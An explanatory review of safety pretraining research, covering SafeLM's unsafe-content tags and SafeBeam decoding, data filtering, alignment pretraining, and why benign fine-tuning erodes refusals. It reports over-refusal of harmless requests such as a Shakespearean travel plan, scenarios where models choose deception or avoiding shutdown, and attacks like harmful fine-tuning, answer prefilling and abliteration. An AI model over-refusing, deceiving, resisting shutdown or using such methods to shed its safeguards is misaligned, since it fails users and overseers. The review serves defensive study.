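The last change to the data marks unsafe passages instead of rewriting them. The researchers inserted a special tag, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in each unsafe passage and never in safe text. The number of tags equals 5% of the passage's length, so a passage of 2,048 tokens gets about 102. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

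During pretraining, the model learns to predict the tag like any other token. Tags make up about 5% of the tokens in unsafe text and never appear in safe text, so the probability the model gives the tag becomes an estimate of whether the text so far is unsafe. Ideally, this probability would be about 5% in unsafe text and close to zero elsewhere.

*SafeBeam* uses this estimate when the model writes an answer. It modifies *beam search*, a standard method that keeps several partial answers, called beams, and extends them all at once. With k beams, each step works as follows:

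1. Extend every beam with its most likely next tokens, which gives a list of candidates.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. Of the rest, keep the k candidates that the model considers most likely as text.

Here is an example with invented numbers, two beams and four candidates.

| Candidate | Probability as text | Probability that the tag comes next |
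|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4.0% |
| B | 25% | 0.2% |
| C | 20% | 3.0% |
| D | 10% | 0.1% |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B, while SafeBeam first discards A and C, then keeps B and D. The tag does not have to appear in the answer.

SafeBeam judges candidates only relative to each other, so it keeps two of the four even if all are harmful, and it may discard the best one even if all are harmless. It also takes more computation, because the model has to process every candidate before the tag probabilities are available. With 4 beams and 10 candidates per beam, that means 40 predictions per step instead of 4. SafeBeam also offers no protection when someone downloads the weights and generates text in the ordinary way.

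### How the experiments worked

All the models used the architecture of SmolLM2, a small language model, and their training data started from its mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. *SafeLM-1.7B*, from Kolter's research group, locuslab, was pretrained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card. That is about 350 tokens per parameter, well below the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to get worse after fine-tuning.

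Such runs are expensive for a university. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a follow-up on timing by members of the same group, reports that one run of this size took six to seven days on 32 high-end graphics processors.

After pretraining, every model went through the same instruction tuning on 200,000 conversations, with safety examples from two public collections mixed in. About 10% of the data were refusals. The baseline therefore had ordinary safety training too, so any difference between the models should come from pretraining. The one exception is that the researchers added some tagged examples to the tuning data for models pretrained with tags, so that tuning would not erase what those models had learned about the tag.

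The final stage was benign fine-tuning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) after each of the three stages. They tested the finished models with harmful requests from four public test sets. Base models do not reliably follow requests, so the researchers rewrote the requests as openings for those models to complete, and released the rewritten versions as a separate test.

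### Results at each stage

Right after pretraining, the standard model produced harmful completions 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%. Maini and colleagues describe the attack success rate of all the models as near zero after safety tuning. A developer who stopped testing at that point would have seen no reason to change the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of math problems, the standard model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the rates for the safety-pretrained models rose much less.

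The paper's figures for the standard model do not quite agree. It also reports that the model's ASR nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training. If the ASR ended at 38.8%, it must have started at about 10%, which is low but not near zero.

School mathematics contains no instructions for harmful acts, so the standard model must have been able to give harmful answers before fine-tuning, as the premise predicts. But the size of the jump depends on how strongly the fine-tuning changed each model. Unlike Watts and colleagues, Maini and colleagues do not report how well each model learned the new task, so a model that looks safer may simply have changed less.

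The headline result in the Maini and colleagues abstract, a fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%, also comes from models tested after the mathematics training. It measures how well safety survives further training and is little guide to how safe a model is when its developer releases it.

### Which part of the data helped

To see what each part of the recipe contributed, the researchers added the parts one at a time and measured ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The last column gives average accuracy on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where they report it.

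| Pretraining data | ASR (%) | Standard tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | |
| Plus moral-education text | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4 | |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe, raising its attack success rate (ASR) by 5 points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material does not learn how to respond to it, which is one side of a wider dispute about filtering. Adding rewritten text lowered ASR by more than 5 points, and refusals and moral-education text each lowered it further.

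The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but adding it lowered ASR by 5.1 points, while adding refusals lowered it by 8.5. Moral education came last of the three and uses the same source material as the refusals, so it might have achieved more if the researchers had added it first. Each row appears to come from a single pretraining run, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the steady fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is more convincing than the change at any one step.

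The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is different because it combines a change in the data (the tags) with a change in how the model generates text (SafeBeam). The researchers do not give a figure for tags without SafeBeam after the mathematics training, so 20.0% is the safer number to rely on for someone who generates text in the usual way.

Average accuracy on the standard tests barely changed, which supports the claim that safety pretraining does not make the model less capable. But two of the nine tests could hardly have shown a loss, because all the models scored near chance. They scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, and 19% to 21% on a commonsense test where guessing gives 20%. On TriviaQA, which measures factual recall, accuracy fell from 35.2% with raw text to 33.3% with the full set of rewritten, refusal and moral-education data. The model trained only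 on the safest text scored slightly higher than the full-set model, at 34.6%, even though preserving facts was the main reason for rewriting.

### Tags in fine-tuning only

Adding tags during pretraining means changing the most expensive stage of training, so Maini and colleagues tested whether a developer could add them during instruction tuning instead. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a model with standard pretraining and tags only in instruction tuning had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 30%, almost four times that of the model with tags in pretraining.

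This overstates the effect of timing if "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in the paper, because the 30% model would then also lack the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. That model improved on its own baseline by about 9 points (38.8% to 30%), a relative reduction of 23%. The model with tags in pretraining and SafeBeam improved on its baseline by about 12 points (20.0% to 8.4%), a relative reduction of 58%. A direct test would use the full set of rewritten data for both models and change only the stage at which the tags appear.

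Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, ran a cleaner comparison with a related method. They insert a short verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", after every 100 words or so of text. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters, like SafeLM, but only 100 billion tokens of pretraining. Under an attack that manipulates the start of the model's answer, the rates of unsafe answers were:

| Where the verdicts appeared | Unsafe answers (%) |
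|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7 |
| Both | 7.5 |

Verdicts in pretraining helped only when fine-tuning also included them. Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning, and adding verdicts to pretraining cut the remaining failures by more than half. After benign fine-tuning, models with verdicts in both stages and models with verdicts only in fine-tuning stayed about equally safe. The two groups differed after fine-tuning on harmful data, which quickly erased the habit of giving verdicts in models that had learned it only in fine-tuning. These tests support the claim by Maini and colleagues that pretraining makes a safety signal more durable, but not that a signal learned in fine-tuning must fail after a little training on mathematics.

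### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero. To check for this, Maini and colleagues sampled 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous and had GPT-4o-mini sort the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

The paper describes the effect on helpfulness in three different ways. It reports "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in the introduction and no apparent loss in the results section, while the chart caption describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful than the standard one.

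Li and colleagues found a clearer problem with ordinary requests. SafeLM gave helpful responses to 88.7% of 300 everyday instructions, compared with 93.7% for their own baseline, a difference of about 15 requests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the baseline 27.4%. SafeLM declined to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate. It also refused to help with an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

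These examples show that the finished model refuses too much, but they don't show that the pretraining data caused it. Li and colleagues tuned their baseline on a different set of instructions, which could account for much of the gap on IFEval. Maini and colleagues gave their standard and safety-pretrained models nearly the same tuning, so their comparison better isolates the effect of pretraining, though they tested a narrower kind of request. SafeLM also had six times as much pretraining as the Tsinghua baseline, and its answers beat a reference model's in 38% of direct comparisons, compared with 23% for the baseline.

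### Tests by other researchers

In June 2026, Li and colleagues described SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. They confirmed that it rarely complied with direct requests for harmful help, but their baseline rarely complied either. Both models often gave unsafe answers when an attacker altered the prompt or the start of the answer. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate against SafeLM rose above 75%, and it was still above 60% with SafeBeam.

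This does not contradict the results of SafeLM's developers, who had tested it after harmless fine-tuning, but it does limit what "natively safe" can mean. The harmful examples may have taught the model something new, but such a large change suggests that safety pretraining had mostly altered what the model tended to do and left much of the underlying ability in place.

Li and colleagues blame part of SafeLM's weakness on the random placement of the tags. A tag can come before the harmful sentence it marks, so the model is not trained to judge what it has just written. Their method places each verdict directly after the text it concerns. In a smaller model, spacing the verdicts 100 words apart led to unsafe answers in 21% of cases under one attack, compared with 27% to 39% when the spacing was 200 words or more.

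However, their method has a weakness similar to SafeBeam's because it works best when the developer controls how people use the model. In their main tests, they mixed 30 of the original tuning examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the model's attack success rate was 20.75% instead of 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 79.5% instead of 7% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Someone who downloads an open model doesn't have to use either measure.

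Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested the intermediate SafeLM checkpoints against an edit that suppresses refusals without further training, in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. The version trained with the full recipe kept refusing most harmful requests, while versions trained on fewer kinds of safety data lost more of their refusals. The tests used only 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts per model. Goyal co-authored both this study and the original SafeLM study.

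ASR figures from different papers are not directly comparable, because the automated judges use different criteria. The SafeLM judge counts an answer as a successful attack only if it is clearly harmful and has some substance, while the Tsinghua judge also counts vague answers and any sign of willingness to help. ASR is also harder to interpret for small models, because they sometimes reply to a harmful request with irrelevant or incoherent text, which lowers ASR even though the model has not refused.

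### Reuse, and what remains untested

Maini and colleagues released the classifier, rewritten text, refusals, moral-education articles and base-model test, and later released the models. The main checkpoint's name refers to rewriting, refusals and moral education but not tags, so users should check whether a given version supports SafeBeam before relying on it.

Other groups have used these resources differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* kept the text that the classifier scored 3 or higher and paired it with an equal amount of harmless text to make a 500-billion-token corpus. Judging by the paper's audit, much of the supposedly harmful half is probably mild.

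Nobody has yet shown how SafeLM's recipe performs in a much larger model. Li and colleagues tested their verdicts in models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters and found an advantage at every size. This is encouraging for safety pretraining in general, but they did not test rewriting or random tags. The SafeLM group notes in its follow-up study that the approach targets broad kinds of harm. Specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, would probably need additional work.

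Repeating the whole recipe for every new model would be expensive. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) investigates whether developers can transfer the benefits of safety pretraining to another model through *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's own outputs. The researchers test the resulting model by fine-tuning it for one pass through GSM8K, a benign dataset of mathematics problems. In a harsher version of the test, they replace some of the problems with an equal number of harmful questions and answers.

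## Whether to filter harmful text, and when to start safety data

SafeLM's developers added safety data from the first step of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (January 2026), Dylan Sam and four of the other developers then tested whether starting later works better. Starting later often worked better when the models generated text in the usual way. They trained one of the models only on safe text, so the experiment is also relevant to a dispute over whether developers should filter harmful text out of pretraining data.

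### Four starting points

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the rewritten text, refusals and other safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% and 60% of the tokens, respectively, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The researchers compare the delay to the way people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. They ran the experiment both with and without tags on unsafe passages.

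Each model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and one pass through the GSM8K math problems. The table shows which starting point for safety data gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) under ordinary sampling and under SafeBeam, which uses the tags to avoid risky continuations.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
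| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | 20% (text); 0% or 20% (caption) | 0% |
| Under automated attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper's text and its chart caption give different starting points for safety data as the best after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so the difference between starting at 0% and at 20% is probably small. The error bands in the charts come from sampling five sets of answers from each model, so they don't show how much results would vary between pretraining runs. Small gaps between starting points could be due to chance.

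Training on safe text alone produced the least safe base model, in line with the earlier SafeLM result. SafeBeam is limited by how well the model has learned the tag, which may explain why it usually did best with tags from the start. The paper concludes that earlier safety data generally makes models more robust. The SafeBeam results and the models fine-tuned on mathematics fit this conclusion better than the other results under ordinary sampling do.

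Introducing safety data early did little harm to the models' usefulness. On harmless requests, models that got safety data earlier refused slightly less under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam they refused slightly more, but the answers they gave were more helpful. Average accuracy on standard tests was 37.2% when safety data started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only.

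The researchers also trained a linear probe to tell safe from unsafe web text, using each model's last-layer activations and 500 examples of each kind. Starting safety data earlier made the two kinds easier to separate, slightly without tags and more clearly with them. The tags train the model to make this distinction, so their larger effect is unsurprising. Better separation did not always bring safer answers. Under ordinary sampling, a later start was often safer, so a model can evidently detect that a request is harmful and still comply.

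### Timing or amount?

An earlier start also means more safety data. If the mixture stays the same once safety data enters it, the model that starts at 0% of training sees 600 billion tokens of that mixture, compared with 480 billion for a 20% start and 240 billion for a 60% start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that the amount alone cannot explain the results because the model with the most safety data is not always the safest.

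This reply rules out only the idea that more safety data is always better. Safety data may help up to some amount and do harm beyond it, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon separated the effect of timing from that of amount by varying when models saw a fixed set of music texts. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in a share of the music texts that ranged from none to all. They then trained each model on the remaining music texts, so that every model saw each text exactly once, and fine-tuned it on chemistry to see how much it forgot about music.

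Moving more of the music data into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training but better at it afterwards. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split is between the extremes. When they trained every model on music until it stopped improving, early exposure made almost no difference before the chemistry training, but models with more early exposure still forgot less afterwards.

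This is good evidence that timing itself matters. But the experiment compares pretraining with a separate later stage, so it does not show when during pretraining safety data should begin. The researchers also tested instruction data and a model with a billion parameters, but they did not test refusals.

### Two results that seem to conflict

The case for filtering is mostly about dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter used a keyword list and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a weaker version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

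The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless but overlaps with knowledge useful for weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they built stricter versions. When the options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models showed no clear loss of general abilities.

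The protection lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to dangerous topics.

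Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Circuit breaking did, but no defence withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* for keeping some harmful text. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models at Harvard on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% 4chan data after several corrections. Scores measure the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100.

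| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

*Steering* shifts the model's activations away from a "toxic" direction while it generates text. The toxic data made the uncorrected model worse but improved every correction. The benefit was large for steering and preference training and small for supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again at higher percentages. Sam and colleagues leave open the possibility of a similar non-monotonic effect in their own data.

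The proposed explanation is geometric. Let v_i be a direction of length 1 that represents feature i inside the model. Its *entanglement* is its greatest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|

At 0, steering along v_i leaves the other features alone. At 1, it changes another feature just as much. With N features in M dimensions, and N greater than M, some overlap is unavoidable, and the largest entanglement is at least

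√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is 0.43. In a toy transformer of that size, giving a rare feature more training data lowered its entanglement. In the larger models, probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average after training with 4chan text. This supports the explanation, but a difference that small may not account for the whole effect of steering.

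Steering has the same weakness as SafeBeam, since anyone who downloads the model can leave it out, and they would then have the more toxic of the two models. Against an automated attack, the toxic data helped only with strong steering, when the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on toxic data and 46% against the clean model. Without steering, it succeeded 82% and 80% of the time, respectively.

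### Knowledge and the disposition to refuse

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate a model's knowledge from its tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical facts come from a small share of documents. A filter can remove nearly all of those documents, and a small amount of later training cannot restore knowledge the model never had. But a model needs no such facts to insult someone or to try to help with a harmful request. A model trained without examples of bad behaviour can therefore still behave badly, and may be less able to recognise when it does.

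The researchers' tests of the SafeLM group's models support this distinction. Models pretrained on filtered data did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. The researchers also added false biology texts to their own filtered data and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Adding the right text may help a model refuse harmful requests, but it does not work well as a replacement for removing facts from the training data.

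The distinction is still a hypothesis, which O'Brien and colleagues proposed to reconcile results from models that differ in size, data and tests. A direct test would remove technical facts from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, train a model on each, and then give both models the same safety training and fine-tuning.

A developer may need both to filter harmful text and to train the model to refuse, because a model without dangerous knowledge can still use what a prompt supplies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out individual tokens did not stop models from learning to refuse questions about the filtered subject. Compared with removing whole documents, it gave a better trade-off between removing dangerous abilities and keeping useful ones, and it worked better in larger models. The paper warns that sufficiently capable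 models might still learn from the few examples the filter misses.

Current filters do not always target specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developer removed personal data and "not safe for work" content and plans to add filters for individual harms later. The existing filters may be worthwhile for privacy and other reasons, but the evidence for durable protection comes from more targeted filters.

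### Text about how AI systems behave

Developers can also try to shape a model's dispositions with text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. The team, mainly at Geodesic Research, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision.

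They then gave the models more than 4,000 scenarios, each with two options, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining data | Article scenarios (%) | Textbook scenarios (%) |
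|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The textbook column is the fairer test, because the researchers had written thousands of documents for each article scenario. Adding good examples still worked much better than filtering there. But filtering also helped, which is some evidence against the idea that it works only for knowledge. It may have helped because it removed descriptions of AI assistants, the character the model had to play.

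The difference lasted through instruction tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on article scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on misaligned examples was also safer than the ordinary one. This resembles the 4chan result, in which exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to correct.

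Starting early added little benefit. Adding the aligned documents throughout pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 13.2% after later training, while adding about a tenth as many in the last 1% of pretraining gave 15.2%. The added text lowered the average score on seven standard tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which leading developers now use widely.

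Evidence from later stages of training is mixed. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that midtraining on 41 million tokens of documents about a model's intended behaviour made alignment fine-tuning more effective at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. But according to Baines, Bostock and colleagues' *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training and that it brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues also cite Anthropic research in which the benefits survived reinforcement learning, so the outcome probably depends on the details of both midtraining and the training that follows.

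Baines and colleagues' experiments show how easily later data can override such text. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same answer. When the two principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lowest price cut that rate to 13%.

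The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would have missed the change. SafeLM was similarly vulnerable, since its refusals mostly survived training on mathematics but not training on harmful answers.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions. Most settings had only one training run and the task is artificial, but the result suggests that developers should use examples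 of good behaviour where possible rather than rely on descriptions.

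## Do these fine-tuning mechanisms explain the loss of safety training?

The standard model in the SafeLM experiments lost many of its refusals after training on school mathematics, and other models also lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on harmless instructions, then sent them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers graded 5 before and after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

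| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

Training on a small number of harmful examples damaged safety much more than training on harmless data. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety from harmless data worse. Mixing 250 refusals into the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 did no better.

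Newer open models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
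|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Full fine-tuning sharply reduced Llama's MMLU score, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, little better than guessing, after 5,000. Few developers would release such a model. The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is more relevant to ordinary use, because Llama kept an MMLU score of 65.3% and still complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

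The damage also varies between models. Max Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fully fine-tuned two small models on 100 school mathematics problems and had another model grade their answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The average score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama 3.2 3B. (Max Springer, of Princeton, is not the Jacob Springer of the overtraining paper.) *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on the same kind of problems. An explanation therefore has to account for why the damage is sometimes severe and sometimes barely visible.

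### What each explanation predicts

Three of the candidates come from the work on ordinary fine-tuning, and the other three come from research on safety training.

| Explanation | What fine-tuning changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distortion | Later layers that all requests share | The model still recognises harm but responds differently |
| Sensitivity | Weights on which refusals depend strongly | The loss grows with the distance moved and the curvature |
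| Task inference | The model's guess about what a prompt calls for | A small cue brings refusals back |
| Shallow safety training | The first few words of an answer | Restoring the opening restores the refusal |
| Pull towards pretraining | The influence of a small safety dataset | The model behaves more like its base model |
| Change of character | The kind of assistant the model imitates | Bad behaviour spreads to harmless questions |

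Several of these explanations predict that a model will keep some knowledge of what is harmful, so finding that knowledge doesn't show which of them is correct. More than one could be true. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) offers another explanation, that fine-tuning does more harm when its examples resemble those used in safety training.

### Changed responses to unchanged features

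The feature-distortion theorem does not apply directly, because a chat model keeps its old head during fine-tuning. The remedy of training the head first also has no obvious counterpart here.

One part of the argument does carry over. Fine-tuning leaves features unchanged in directions that its data do not cover, but it changes weights that every input shares. In the earlier two-number example, take a finished model with v = 1.41 and feature weights (0.707, 0.707), which outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now fine-tune it to output 2 for (1, 0). The difference v² − b₁² stays at 1.5 and vb₁ must reach 2, so training ends at v ≈ 1.70 and b₁ ≈ 1.18. The output for (0, 1) becomes

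1.70 × 0.707 ≈ 1.20

although that input was never in the fine-tuning data and its feature is the same as before. If (1, 0) stands for ordinary requests and (0, 1) for harmful ones, training on ordinary requests has changed the response to harmful ones.

Some evidence is consistent with these mechanisms. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take speech or other sound as input. Harmless fine-tuning data, chosen for its closeness to harmful data, raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The models could still detect harm internally but often no longer refused.

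However, the linear model predicts that the response will change, but not that refusals will weaken. If the second feature weight were −0.707, the output for (0, 1) would go from −1 to −1.20, so if negative outputs represented refusals, the refusal would become stronger. Also, in the tests on real image networks, the features of unfamiliar inputs moved almost as far as those of familiar ones. Feature distortion is therefore a useful analogy for the loss of refusals, but it explains little about the size or direction of the effect.

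### The curvature of refusals

The sensitivity account is easier to transfer because its formula applies to any behaviour. Max Springer and colleagues measure a skill, such as refusing, by the average log-probability that the model gives to good responses. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss of skill is about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of those responses depend on each direction in the weights. This has the same form as the Carnegie Mellon formula for forgetting. But Watts and colleagues measured curvature and forgetting on pretraining text and general tests. A model could be flat for web text and steep for refusals, and then their results would not show how well its refusals survive.

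Max Springer and colleagues found that refusals depend strongly on only a few directions in weight space. This makes the damage from harmless training puzzling. If fine-tuning moved n weights in a random direction, about d/n of the squared movement would fall along d sensitive directions. With 100 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is one part in 30 million.

Their answer is that the path of training bends. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

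Δ ≈ −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g

Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, the second term can point into them. Movement in those directions then grows with t², and because the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the length of a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. If g already points partly into the sensitive directions, the damage starts earlier and grows with t².

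The researchers call this degradation inevitable, but their proof covers only the start of training and assumes that the path bends in the harmful direction. They did not measure the bending because it would take too much computation. Their experiments calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions, which does not test the fourth-power law. With full fine-tuning, this score was usually higher for datasets that did more damage, but it did not single out one harmful subset of Alpaca. It also did not work well for LoRA.

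Guo and colleagues also found that refusals depend on few directions, but they reached a different conclusion about how steep those directions are. In their measurements, additional safety training lowered the curvature for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for answering science questions. They conclude that this local rise makes refusals fragile.

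The rise in curvature may instead be partly a symptom of weakened refusals. The curvature measure averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. In the simplest case, a model with one adjustable score and a refusal probability of p, that squared gradient is (1 − p)². When p falls from 99% to 90%, the measured curvature rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, because the model is less certain to refuse. A measurement taken after the refusals have weakened therefore cannot show that curvature caused the weakening.

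Two other results support the broader idea that ordinary changes to the weights are enough to damage safety training. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data still raised Llama's ASR to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples in the same test. LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, did much less damage with 100 examples. The models may also have learned less with LoRA, which could explain part of the difference.

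Guo and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization during fine-tuning. With 100 examples, Llama's ASR was 63.3% instead of 75.4%, and Qwen's was 32.7% instead of 63.6%. With 5,000 examples, there was almost no benefit for Llama and none for Qwen. These tests changed the fine-tuning step, so they do not show whether a base model pretrained to be flatter would keep its refusals better.

### Suppressed or erased?

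If fine-tuning has only changed the model's guess about what a prompt calls for, as in the task-inference experiments, refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers also restored some refusals without retraining by making each answer begin with an apology. This lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another that had less additional safety training.

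They also tracked the signals for refusing and complying through the layers of a fine-tuned model. The signal for refusal words still grew in the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. One would expect this if the knowledge survived but was outweighed by something else.

Another of their experiments is weaker than it looks. They copied the safe model's internal state after its last layer, at the first word of the answer, into the fine-tuned model, and this restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the output head computes the first word directly from that state, so copying it would restore almost all of that preference no matter where in the network the damage had occurred.

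The model might also have recovered quickly because refusing is simple enough to learn anew from ten examples, or because the examples taught it to refuse too much. A control would be to give the same ten examples to a similar model that never had safety training. If that model needed many more examples, the fine-tuned one must have kept something from its safety training. The earlier experiment on forgotten facts about invented people avoided this ambiguity.

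*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposed, based on experiments with Gemma and Llama 2, that safety training mainly changes how answers begin. If so, an apology at the start of an answer is especially effective. The paper's fine-tuning method limits changes to the model's probabilities for the first few tokens.

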